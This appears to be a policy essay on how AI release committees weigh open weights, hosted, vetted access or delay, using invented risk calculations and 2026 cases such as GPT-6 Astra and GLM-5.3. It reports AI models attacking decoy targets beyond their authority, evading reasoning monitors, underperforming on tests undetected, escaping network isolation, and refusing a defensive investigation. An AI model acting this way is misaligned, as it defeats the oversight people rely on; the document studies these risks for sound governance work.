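An invented example shows what learning more can be worth. Suppose publishing the weights brings $50 million in benefits if the model is safe and $1 billion in losses if it isn't, and the committee thinks there is a 5% chance that it isn't. The expected value of publishing now, in millions of dollars, is

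$$0.95 \times 50 - 0.05 \times 1000 = -2.5$$

Three more months of testing would cost $5 million and have an 80% chance of exposing a dangerous model, which the developer would then withhold. The expected value becomes

$$0.95 \times 50 - 0.05 \times 0.2 \times 1000 - 5 = 32.5$$

The delay is therefore worth $35 million. If the tests had no chance of exposing the danger, the delay would only add $5 million to the cost. During the three months that the model is offered as a hosted service, the developer's testers would have to retrain it themselves, as attackers might. Hosting alone would show the developer how customers try to misuse the protected model, but not what attackers could do after retraining it.

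### From finding to lever

The next table lists the main findings a committee might have in front of it and the lever each one supports.

| Finding | Lever it supports | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| After malicious fine-tuning, the model adds little to each actor's best substitute and stays below the capability threshold | open weights | attackers gain little, and the total danger is still tolerable |
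| The tuned model passes the threshold, but the hosted safeguards are strong | general hosted access, without customer fine-tuning in that field | the safeguards work only on the developer's servers, and fine-tuning could remove some of them |
| The model is very valuable to defenders and gives attackers high uplift | vetted access | defenders and attackers make similar requests, so the developer has to know who is asking |
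| The model could do serious harm and its safeguards are weak | delay | the developer can strengthen the safeguards and test again |
| The model exceeds its authority in tests | delay, with tight limits on internal use | vetting the users doesn't help when the model itself causes the harm |
| A tail scenario is large, and the release would be irreversible | withholding the weights | the developer couldn't respond if the scenario began |
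| Attackers will have an equally good substitute within months | delay, but only if defenders can use the time | the danger will arrive anyway, so preparation matters most |

Releasing open weights requires both conditions in the first row. OpenAI judged in 2025 that gpt-oss met them. A model that adds little to its substitutes may still be above the threshold because those substitutes have become dangerous too, and publishing it would then add to the small increases described earlier. A model below the threshold may still be far more capable than anything a particular attacker can get now.

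Findings about the same model can support different forms of release. For example, a model might stay below every threshold in an ordinary test, while a well-funded group could still use its weights to cause a very large loss. The committee should then normally choose the more reversible form, since it can move to a less reversible one when it knows more. But this rule makes legitimate users wait longer, and a committee that always finds one more thing to test would never publish anything. A delay should therefore have an end date and a list of results that would end it sooner.

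The earlier example shows how to work out the last row of the table. With 300 attempts a year, a rise of three percentage points in the success rate gave nine extra successful attacks a year until a rival published an equally capable model. A two-month delay prevents one or two of these attacks, but every legitimate user goes without the model during that time.

A delay prevents more attacks if defenders have the model during it. Suppose attackers will succeed 12 times a year once the rival's model is out, and defenders use the two months to fix a third of the flaws those attacks depend on. The fixes prevent four more attacks a year for as long as those flaws would otherwise have stayed open. Most of this benefit is lost if nobody outside the company has the model during the delay.

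### Red, yellow and green zones

The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework (Tse and colleagues, November 2026) asks developers to judge four things together when deciding on a release: where people will deploy the model, who might misuse it, what it can do after tuning by a well-resourced actor, and how well society could withstand the harm. The first three determine how much danger the release creates. Because the fourth can change over time, a model that was unacceptable to release in August could be acceptable in December if defenders had used the time to fix their systems.

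| Zone | Meaning | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | the remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even for uncensored or maliciously tuned copies | publishes the weights with documentation, and follows their effects through the channels it has |
| Yellow | the risk is tolerable only with safeguards by the developer and by platforms that host the model | releases in stages, admits vetted researchers, or offers hosted access while it evaluates the weights |
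| Red | the model crosses a red line for a particular danger, such as cyber offence or biological threats | suspends the release and re-evaluates the model |

Open-weight and hosted models differ most in the yellow zone. A developer can release a hosted yellow model to the public with identity checks, filters and monitoring. An open-weight developer can't rely on these, so in practice it has to keep a yellow model hosted or restrict who can download it. Tse and colleagues also argue that an open-weight model should count as crossing a danger threshold at a lower level of capability than a hosted one. If an open-weight model turns out to be red after release, the developer has to rely on others to respond, such as platforms that can check who downloads copies and monitor their use.

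The zones match the table of findings on most points but are less precise. The framework calls for a "holistic judgment" and gives no numbers for the boundaries between zones, so two committees could put the same model in different zones. It also leaves out loss of control, because the evidence so far doesn't show that open weights make it worse. A committee using the zones would have to assess unauthorised action by agents separately.

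The framework also recommends more intensive testing for an open-weight model that exceeds the best closed models than for one that only equals them. *GLM-5.3* shows that this can be hard to apply. In Z.ai's own tests of finding software flaws, the model scored 84.5%, slightly ahead of the best American models at 83.8% and 83.6%. In tests of exploiting flaws, it scored 54.4%, while they scored 78.0% and 76.5%. Exploitation is closer to the harm, but an attacker who already writes good exploits may mainly need help finding flaws. A committee should base the level of testing on whichever skill the attackers in its profiles lack.

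### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model that it would give only to selected organisations, a decision it attributes to the model's large increase in capabilities. The access programme, *Project Glasswing*, began with 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Fortune (2026) reports that roughly 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software received access to scan their own systems and open-source code.

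This fits two rows of the table. The model was valuable to defenders and dangerous in attackers' hands, which supports vetted access. Anthropic also expected that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate", and it gave the partners time to prepare. In June the company released a version that Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* describes as safer, so restricting the first version also gave Anthropic two months to work on safeguards.

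Anthropic published a long system card with its test results, and an assessment of the risk that the model might act against the company, but its policy doesn't explain why it restricted the model. A comment on the LessWrong post *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier* quotes the system card as stating that the restriction doesn't stem from the requirements of the Responsible Scaling Policy. The commenter contrasts two readings. Either the policy failed to stop a model that Anthropic itself thought too dangerous for general release, or Anthropic had found a specific threat and responded to it, without the model being dangerous in the ways the policy covers. On either reading, outsiders couldn't have predicted the restriction from the policy, and they can't use the policy to predict when Anthropic would restrict another model.

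Anthropic's policy requires it to explain how a significantly more capable model changes its earlier risk analysis. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that the company didn't publish this explanation when the policy required it. The delay matters less to the committee, which presumably saw the analysis, than to outsiders, who might have found a mistake in it before partners started using the model.

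### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI released Astra generally with safeguards but limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. It planned to give more defenders that access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI had delayed the launch by some weeks, and Axios reports that the company told the US government about the delay voluntarily.

The published evidence that Astra was dangerous is unusually detailed. According to OpenAI, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI was concerned that the model's training data might have included material from the test, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened web browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

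OpenAI also tested whether Astra would exceed its authority. The company gave models very hard hacking tasks and placed decoy targets nearby to see whether they would attack those instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its production safeguards, tried to reach the decoys in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. The announcement should have included the number of tests, because no attempts in 50 tests would still be consistent with a true rate of nearly 6%.

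Some of the evidence counts against the release. OpenAI relies partly on monitors that read a model's written reasoning, and it reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. OpenAI responds that these results come mostly from tests in which it instructed the model to hide, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol.

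That is a fair reason not to treat the result as proof that the safeguards have failed. But a developer that depends on monitoring and finds its models getting harder to monitor should set a date for testing the monitors again, and decide beforehand what result would make it restrict access. OpenAI says it is still investigating, and doesn't specify in its summary what result would make it do so.

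On balance, the evidence supports the form of release OpenAI chose, provided the safeguards work as well as OpenAI reports. Forlini reports that the testers include the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name these organisations. Withholding the names may protect the organisations from attackers who want to steal their access. It also prevents outsiders from checking whether OpenAI chose the defenders who could do most with the model.

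### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and held back the weights for two weeks of safety tests before releasing them on 28 August. Baptista and Chen quote a Concordia AI researcher who thought this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai also reserved sensitive exploit features for vetted security partners.

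The framework by Tse and colleagues presents this as a model of staged release, with access for vetted partners first, then hosted access, then the weights. Z.AI co-wrote the framework, so this is partly the company's account of its own conduct. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, published before the weights were, already lists public subscriptions from $18 a month. So the partners had the model to themselves for less than two weeks after the announcement, although some may have had it earlier.

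According to the table, the published evidence doesn't support releasing GLM-5.3 with open weights. In Z.ai's own comparison, GLM-5.3 scored 22 points higher at exploiting flaws than Kimi K3, the strongest open-weight rival tested. That is a large gain for an attacker who wants a private copy. The model card reports neither a result after malicious fine-tuning nor the findings from the two weeks of safety tests. Unless those tests justified publishing the weights, the evidence supported vetted or general hosted access.

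Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned three days after the launch that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He runs a competitor, and its own agents had recently broken into Hugging Face, so he has a stake in the question. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that such alarm may be exaggerated. In government tests, Kimi K3 did not reach the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing on the target, in any of 41 exploitation tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in 20 on average. However, GLM-5.3 is stronger than Kimi K3, so these results don't show what it can do.

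Z.ai acknowledged that publishing the weights would end its control over the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The licence for *GLM-5.3* requires a security review only from organisations with over $10 billion in annual revenue that want to offer the model as a service. This requirement may influence large cloud companies, but it does not stop a criminal from misusing a private copy.

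### GPT-6.1 Astra and decisions since October

On 28 September, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns. The company said it needed to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. This case fits the table's row for a model that exceeds its authority, where the listed response is delay.

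OpenAI doesn't seem to have published measurements to support the decision, so outsiders can't tell how often the model exceeded its authority, how serious the cases were or what result would allow a release. Although a company has less reason to explain holding a model back than releasing a dangerous one, other developers are training similar models and would learn more from a failure rate than from the news that OpenAI was worried.

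Google made a similar choice two days later. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company would withhold its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for now and restrict who could use it.

The decisions made public in November were mostly about training and internal use. unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after an internal research model got past its network isolation. OpenAI disclosed these dates on 18 November, along with a requirement to keep frontier training environments separate from the internet. The pause shows that a committee may need to restrict a model before anyone proposes releasing it.

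Anthropic went further at the end of the month, pausing the general release of new advanced models and moving the start of its next model's training from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also introduced a 14-day wait before staff can use a newly trained model to research future ones, which is in effect a delay on internal use.

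Fourteen days is enough time to run many automated tests for unauthorised action, but not a trial with human participants, like the one in the Boston laboratory. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the training delay as proactive and not a response to a particular safety risk. The delay is hard to compare with the table because the company hasn't named a finding that led to it or one that would extend it.

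Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have been debating stricter limits. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, draws on more than two dozen sources who see the gap between AI's power and human control widening. According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, which relays her report, one option under consideration is to offer the strongest models only for enterprise, scientific and mathematical work.

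A broad version of withholding a feature would work for mathematics, where a developer could release proofs without releasing the model. It would be much less secure for enterprise work such as programming, because the developer would have to tell ordinary programming from hacking in every request. Some employees want to stop training new models. Anthropic told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't automatically make it safe, so a committee can't recommend internal use just because it hasn't finished its other tests.

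### Who gets vetted access

Three of the releases above used vetted access, and people who want AI's benefits to spread widely have a serious objection to it. The developer decides who gets the best defensive tool, and it tends to choose large organisations. Most of Project Glasswing's launch partners are among the world's largest companies. They can fix their own products first, and they may learn about flaws in a competitor's software before the competitor does. A regional hospital or a volunteer who maintains a free software library has to wait.

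The developer may also have a financial interest in which testers it chooses. Forlini reports that OpenAI regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. A company could easily prefer a future customer to a small organisation that needs the model more.

Hugging Face's experience supports the objection. When OpenAI's models attacked it, the company tried to investigate with Anthropic's models, which refused. It then turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could use without anyone's permission. Tse and colleagues argue more generally that defenders who can run and adapt a model on their own machines respond faster and depend less on a few suppliers. They add that open weights spread the ability to govern and benefit from AI beyond a few powerful countries and companies.

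Supporters of vetted access can reply that it benefits many people who never use the model. When a partner fixes a flaw in the Linux kernel, every hospital that installs the update is safer. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by June, when the company began adding about 150 organisations. Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in usage credits, which may help charities and volunteer projects that couldn't afford the model.

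Anthropic's figures show that the programme found many flaws, but they are weaker evidence of how much safer anyone became. Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it and users install the fix, so the committee should ask how many flaws were fixed, counted separately for shared software and the partners' own systems. Repairs to shared software also don't help a hospital with a badly configured network, or one that needs assistance during an attack.

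Admitting more organisations makes access fairer but gives attackers more ways to get in. If each organisation has an independent 0.5% chance a year of letting an attacker use its access, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 22% with 50 organisations and about 63% with 200. This risk is much more tolerable than the risk of publishing the weights, because the developer can end an attacker's access once it notices, but it is still a reason not to admit everyone who asks.

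Releasing open weights would give small defenders access to the model, but attackers would get it on the same day. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that the overall risk falls only if defenders adapt faster than attackers gain access and models improve. A small hospital is unlikely to adapt that fast, because it has few people to run a large model or install fixes. Early publication may therefore do the most harm to the same defenders that vetted access excludes.

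Small defenders can also benefit without access to the model. Axios reports that Z.ai lets maintainers of open-source software have a GLM model scan their public code for bugs. The maintainer gets a list of flaws, and the developer keeps control of the model. This doesn't help with private systems or live attacks, but it costs the maintainer little and gives an attacker less than direct access would.

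Vetted access is justified for a model that is both very useful to defenders and very dangerous, as long as the developer treats the restriction as temporary and plans for people who don't have access. Before recommending it, a committee should ask for published admission criteria, applied by someone other than the sales staff. The plan should include a scanning service for small maintainers, a way for an organisation under attack to get help within hours, and a date on which the restriction ends unless new evidence supports extending it.

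## A complete evidence file, worked through with numbers

Every figure in this case is invented. A developer has trained a model that finds flaws in software, and its release committee has to choose between publishing the weights and offering the model only as a hosted service. The file estimates how many times a year three kinds of attacker would try to break into an organisation, and how often they would succeed.

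| Attacker | Attempts a year | Success with the best substitute | With open weights | With hosted access | Loss per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 2,000 | 0.5% | 2.5% | 0.8% | $1 million |
| Criminal groups | 100 | 20% | 35% | 22% | $10 million |
| State teams | 10 | 60% | 65% | 60% | $50 million |

The hosted rates are lower because attackers have to get past refusals, monitoring and bans. The open-weights rates assume someone has removed the safeguards and retrained the model.

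The file also contains one tail scenario, an attack through software that thousands of organisations share, with a loss of $100 billion. Publishing the weights would make it 0.5 percentage points likelier each year, and hosted access would make it 0.05 points likelier. The formula for added harm turns these estimates into yearly losses. For criminal groups with open weights, for example, it gives

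$$100 \times (0.35 - 0.20) \times \$10\text{ million} = \$150\text{ million}$$

| | Added successes, open weights | Added loss, open weights | Added successes, hosted | Added loss, hosted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 40 | $40 million | 6 | $6 million |
| Criminal groups | 15 | $150 million | 2 | $20 million |
| State teams | 0.5 | $25 million | 0 | $0 |
| All ordinary attacks | 55.5 | $215 million | 8 | $26 million |
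| Tail scenario | – | $500 million | – | $50 million |
| Total | – | $715 million | – | $76 million |

Publishing the weights therefore causes $639 million more expected harm a year than hosting the model, so it is only worth doing if it also brings at least that much more benefit. A hospital that can't send its code to an outside server would add to this extra benefit, but a bank that would be equally happy with the hosted model wouldn't.

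### Where the harm comes from

Novices account for 72% of the added successes under open weights but only 19% of the added ordinary loss. Criminal groups account for 27% of the successes and 70% of the loss. A committee that looked only at the number of newly enabled users, or at the fivefold rise in the novices' success rate, would concentrate on the wrong attackers. If early access for defenders could halve the added loss from one group, it would save $20 million a year if that group were novices and $75 million if it were criminal groups. Which group matters most depends on the kind of harm. A novice who starts an epidemic may kill as many people as an expert would, so in biology the number of newly enabled users deserves much more weight.

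The tail scenario supplies 70% of the open-weights total, and its probability is the least certain number in the file. If the assessors think the true probability lies between 0.05% and 2%, the open-weights total runs from $265 million to about $2.2 billion. With the hosted figures unchanged, the extra benefit needed to justify publication runs from $189 million to about $2.1 billion. The committee shouldn't report the $715 million figure without that range.

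### The measurement most likely to change the choice

Suppose outside economists put the extra benefit of open weights at $500 million a year. On the central estimates, hosted access is better by $139 million. The next table changes one input at a time and shows the extra harm from open weights compared with hosted access. A result below $500 million would favour publishing the weights.

| Input | Range | Extra harm from open weights |
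|---|---|---|
| Chance of the tail scenario with open weights | 0.05% to 2% | $189 million to $2,139 million |
| Attempts by criminal groups | 33 to 300 | $552 million to $899 million |
| Criminal groups' success with open weights | 25% to 45% | $539 million to $739 million |
| Attempts by novices | 667 to 6,000 | $616 million to $707 million |
| Novices' success with open weights | 1% to 5% | $609 million to $689 million |
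| State teams' success with open weights | 60% to 65%, or up to 70% | $614 million to $664 million |

Only the tail estimate can reverse the choice by itself. Setting the other five estimates to their most favourable values together lowers the extra harm to about $461 million, just below the benefit. A trial with novices, which might cost a couple of million dollars, would almost certainly not change this decision. The estimate of the benefit matters too, because hosted access stops being the better choice once the extra benefit passes $639 million. The committee should get that estimate from someone who doesn't gain from publication.

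Nobody can test the tail scenario directly, but testers can narrow one of its steps. Suppose the 0.5% is the product of four estimates:

- a 20% chance that a well-funded group retrains the model this year
- a 25% chance that retraining makes the model able to break widely used software on a large scale
- a 20% chance that the group then attacks many organisations at once
- a 50% chance that defenders fail to contain the attack.

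A well-funded malicious fine-tuning test would change the 25% estimate. Suppose it has a 27% chance of finding the ability, which would raise the estimate to 80%, and a 73% chance of not finding it, which would lower the estimate to 5%. The tail probability would then be 1.6% or 0.1%. The committee would keep the model hosted at 1.6%, but at 0.1% open weights would cause only $239 million more harm than hosting, and publishing them would be $261 million better than hosting overall. The test is therefore worth about 0.73 × $261 million, or $190 million a year, and would cost perhaps $5 million. Waiting for the result has no expected cost, because hosted access is the better choice on the present evidence.

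The calculation depends heavily on how much a clean result reassures the committee. Publication is the better choice only if the estimate for that step falls below about 18%. If the specialists think a better-funded team could succeed where the testers failed, and would lower the 25% only to 20%, a clean test would not change the decision. They should agree on how far a clean result would lower the estimate before the test begins, when nobody knows which answer would suit the product team.

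### One page for each item

The minimum file has one page for each of the five items. Each page gives the result and its range, the date, who did the work, the score that would count as dangerous, and what finding would change the recommendation. The raw results go in an annex. A single page is short enough for the chief executive to read and makes gaps hard to hide.

A page needs more evidence when more harm could occur before the developer notices and reverses a mistake. A 60-day pilot of the invented model with a few dozen vetted organisations would have 2% of the use that general hosted access would have. If harm scales with use, the expected loss is $76 million × 60/365 × 2%, or about $250,000. If the tail risk doesn't shrink with the number of users, the loss could be about $8 million. Publishing the weights adds $715 million a year, and the developer can't control when that ends.

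| Page | Bare pass for a small reversible pilot | Bare pass for open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | a dated list of each attacker's best option, from published results | the strongest open-weight rivals, tested in the past three months on the same tasks, with the same tools and their refusals removed |
| Malicious fine-tuning | scores from a copy that doesn't refuse | scores for a cheap attacker and a well-funded one, with margins of error and a list of what testers didn't try |
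| Newly enabled users | a range based on trials of similar models | a trial of this model or a close equivalent, or the highest estimate that existing evidence allows |
| Safeguard friction | one round of attacks on the complete safeguards, a shutdown drill and a count of wrongful refusals | the cost of removing each safeguard, with no credit for those that work only on the developer's servers |
| Tail scenarios | theft, shared failure and unauthorised action, each with a tested way to interrupt it | the same, plus retraining by a well-funded group, with ranges from at least two assessors and the probability that would reverse the decision |

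Large developers already run most of the tests in the pilot column. The requirements for general hosted access fall between those in the two columns. They include the complete safeguard tests and, if customers can tune the model, a test of malicious fine-tuning through the customer interface.

Meeting the requirements in a column means only that the committee has enough evidence to decide. The invented model could meet every requirement for open weights and still be too dangerous to publish.

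### Thresholds fixed before testing

A developer that hasn't committed to a test and a threshold can report whichever result looks reassuring. If a dangerous model has a 20% chance of scoring below the danger line on any one test, it has an 89% chance of doing so on at least one of ten independent tests.

Researchers in medicine and economics had the same problem with trials and responded by committing to an analysis in advance. Zhang proposes something similar for AI. The developer would describe the attackers it has in mind before designing its tests, and an independent body would log those profiles with a timestamp before the results were known, much as the American Economic Association does for economic trials. Auditors would check the developer's policy first and then, at each release, whether the tests matched the profiles. Zhang models these audits on ISO 9001, an international quality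 management standard.

A developer can still register a lax threshold, but registration lets others see that it was lax from the start. Developers find better ways of testing partway through more often than people running drug trials do, so the rules have to allow changes. The file should give the date of and reason for each change, and the result under both the old plan and the new one. Hong and colleagues separated their planned analyses from later ones in much this way.

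Current practice does some of this. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has preset danger scores and calls for a pass mark for each safeguard. But the decision on whether a model has crossed a capability threshold also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", which leaves room to explain away a bad score. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template written for a hypothetical developer, has an unambiguous threshold. A model reaches the cyber tier if it succeeds half the time on attack challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours.

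A release committee needs thresholds based on measures close to the harm, because the choice of measure matters as much as the number. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants shared capability limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. It would probably also have missed GLM-5.3's jump in hacking ability, which came from post-training.

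### From test results to an argument

Even with fixed thresholds, five pages of results don't explain why a release is acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power use safety cases to explain this, and an AI developer can use the same format without claiming the same rigour. OpenAI thinks that rigour will be hard to match because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* describes three arguments that a safety case for AI usually relies on. The developer can argue that the model lacks the dangerous ability, that controls would prevent harm even if it has the ability, or that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. A developer can use all three for a hosted model. If the weights are open, an attacker can discard the controls and train the model to behave differently, so only the argument from inability is left,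 and it has to hold even after malicious fine-tuning. This is why the open-weights column on that page requires so much more.

The committee can ask for each claim in one sentence, followed by the evidence for it and the most plausible way it could be false. In the invented case, the claim for hosted access might be that safeguards limit criminal groups to a 22% success rate. That would be false if a universal jailbreak spread faster than the response team could fix it, so the file would need the team's actual repair times.

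### When an item is missing

A committee must not count a harm as zero just because it is hard to estimate. If the committee in the invented case had left out the tail scenario for that reason, open weights would have appeared to cause only $189 million more harm than hosting. That is less than the extra benefit of $500 million, so the committee would have recommended publication.

A better rule is to use the worst credible value until someone supplies a measurement. If nobody has tested criminal groups' success with the open model, the committee enters 45%, and the open-weights total rises from $715 million to $815 million. This gives the people who want the release a reason to pay for the test. The rule can make a release look far more dangerous than it is if the committee picks an absurd worst case, so a named specialist should have to defend the value.

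Developers' policies already apply this idea in places. METR's template places a model in its biological danger tier if the model scores about as well as others that their developers already treat as dangerous. Later evidence, such as a laboratory trial, can overturn that presumption. If a model may have deliberately done badly on a safety test, OpenAI's framework allows testers to replace the suspect score with a conservative upper bound.

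For a pilot, the committee can accept one missing page if it enters the worst value in its place, the recommendation still holds with that value, and the page is due before the pilot ends. For open weights, the developer should not publish the weights if any page is missing. It can still offer hosted access, so the rule delays the benefits of open weights without blocking the model altogether.

A file can also miss dangers that nobody listed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most of the twelve developers it assessed scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. A few days of open-ended testing, in which people look for dangers the file doesn't mention, could be added to either column with little extra work.

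### Outside review

The people who built the model usually run the tests, so someone who gains nothing from the launch should review the file. For a pilot, an employee from another department may be enough. For open weights, the reviewers should come from outside the company. They need the raw results, a copy of the model without refusals, permission to run their own tests, and time for the developer to act on what they find. In METR's review of gpt-oss, OpenAI allowed only 14 working days for that.

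OpenAI's framework doesn't guarantee any of this. It provides for independent testing when OpenAI judges that a deployment warrants it and when testing is "available and feasible". The company's Safety Advisory Group may ask for outside opinions but doesn't have to.

In November 2026 OpenAI began a more ambitious programme with four organisations, which ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* names as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, sets out the terms for Apollo, which are a useful starting point for a release review. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask for the removal of confidential information, but not of a finding because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

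The access is narrower than the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if employees outside a pre-approved list contact Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. One outside researcher pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

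A reviewer of a release decision can probably manage without the company's internal messages. Being free to choose whom to interview matters more, because an approved list is likely to leave out the employee who thinks a test was badly designed. The programme also concentrates on whether models misbehave and whether OpenAI would notice. That helps with the tail page, but somebody else has to check the estimates of what attackers could do.

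### Recorded dissent

Seven members of a committee might put the yearly chance of the invented tail scenario at 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.3%, 0.5%, 1% and 3%. The median is 0.3%, which favours publishing the weights. The mean is 0.74%, which favours hosting by a wide margin. Reporting only that "the committee estimates 0.3%" would hide the disagreement and the fact that the decision depends on it.

Members should therefore write down their estimates before discussing them, and the file should include all of them. Anyone who disagrees with the recommendation should be able to attach a page, which the chair can't edit, stating what evidence would change their mind. The page should go to the board as well as the chief executive. Under OpenAI's framework, the company documents the group's decision and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary, but the framework doesn't mention minority opinions.

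People will write such pages only if they think it is safe. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. Reporter.gr's *H OpenAI αρνείται ότι απέλυσε ερευνητές που προειδοποιούσαν για τους κινδύνους* reports that they had written to the board and the company's safety committees, asking OpenAI to suspend development of models that would be harder to monitor. OpenAI denies that the dismissals were related to their safety concerns and says it agrees with the letter's basic principle. Outsiders can't settle the dispute, but colleagues who saw the events may still be slower to put an objection in writing. Requiring every member to submit an estimate helps, because dissenters then don't have to volunteer.

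### Changes that trigger a retest

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that developers typically plan tests before deployment, during training and after deployment. A committee has to decide what would make it review a file again after launch, including some of the developer's own changes. OpenAI's framework covers new features and forms of access, as well as small updates and distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate larger ones) that bring an unexpected increase in abilities.

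Events elsewhere can change the answer just as much. Suppose a rival publishes an open-weight model that raises criminal groups' success from 20% to 30%. Releasing the invented model's weights would then add five criminal successes a year instead of 15, and the ordinary loss would fall from $215 million to $115 million. If a new jailbreak let criminal groups reach 35% with the hosted model, the hosted total would rise from $76 million to $206 million. The file should list both kinds of event and specify a light retest of the affected page in most cases, or a full retest if the new figure could reverse the recommendation.

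A review on a fixed date can catch what the list misses. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI commits under EU rules to reassess at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. Six months is too long for the page on substitutes, because open-weight models may catch up with closed ones in about four. Checking that page quarterly would take little work.

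### Whether tests can show that a model is safe

David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the research institute Mila, told a Canadian parliamentary committee in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Zhang, who quotes him, adds that Anthropic said the same month that it might soon be difficult or impossible to clearly rule out its next capability threshold. If Krueger and Anthropic are right, a file full of clean results could be worse than no file, because it would give a committee unjustified confidence.

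For most of these tests, Krueger is right that they set only a lower bound on what a model can do. So in the invented case, the clean fine-tuning test lowered the estimate for one step to 5%, not zero, and a sceptical specialist might leave it at 20%.

But a committee has to choose between forms of release, not prove that a model is safe, and imperfect evidence can show that one form is much more dangerous than another. In the invented case, the ordinary harm from hosted access is about an eighth of that from open weights, and the committee can learn this without ruling anything out. Krueger's objection is strongest against open weights, because the developer can't recall them and can justify releasing them only with the argument from inability. As models improve, that argument will get harder to make, and the minimum file will support publishing the weights of fewer of the strongest models.

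### Whether an advisory committee can resist commercial pressure

A good file may also make no difference, because OpenAI's chief executive can decide without the committee and is also responsible for the company's growth. In the invented case, most of the $639 million in extra harm would fall on people outside the company, while the company itself would bear any lost sales. Legal penalties barely change this imbalance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own safety framework, but that what counts as a violation is still unclear.

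The same assessment found weak checks inside most companies. The median developer scored zero for having a dedicated risk executive, and seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors. ITPro reports that California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges 80 loss-of-control incidents and a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. These are allegations, but they describe the conditions under which a chief executive would be most likely to overrule a cautious committee.

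Companies do sometimes make large commercial sacrifices for safety. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra and paused training, which InfoCom describes as a competitive disadvantage, and says it did so without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. These decisions are weak evidence that the committee has influence, because OpenAI hasn't published what the Safety Advisory Group recommended in either case, and both followed a public scandal.

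For reversible releases, the committee's advice is probably enough if the chief executive has to give written reasons for departing from it. Even if the committee could veto every release, the chief executive could still replace its members, and a committee that took the blame for accidents but got no credit for benefits might reject too much. For models that can do substantial AI research, METR's template requires both a governance board and an outside organisation to approve the safety case before employees use the model.

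Open weights need a similar rule because OpenAI's board can reverse a release decision but can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. If the committee objects to publication, or if a page of the file is missing, the weights should stay unpublished until the board's safety committee has read the file, including any dissent, and voted.
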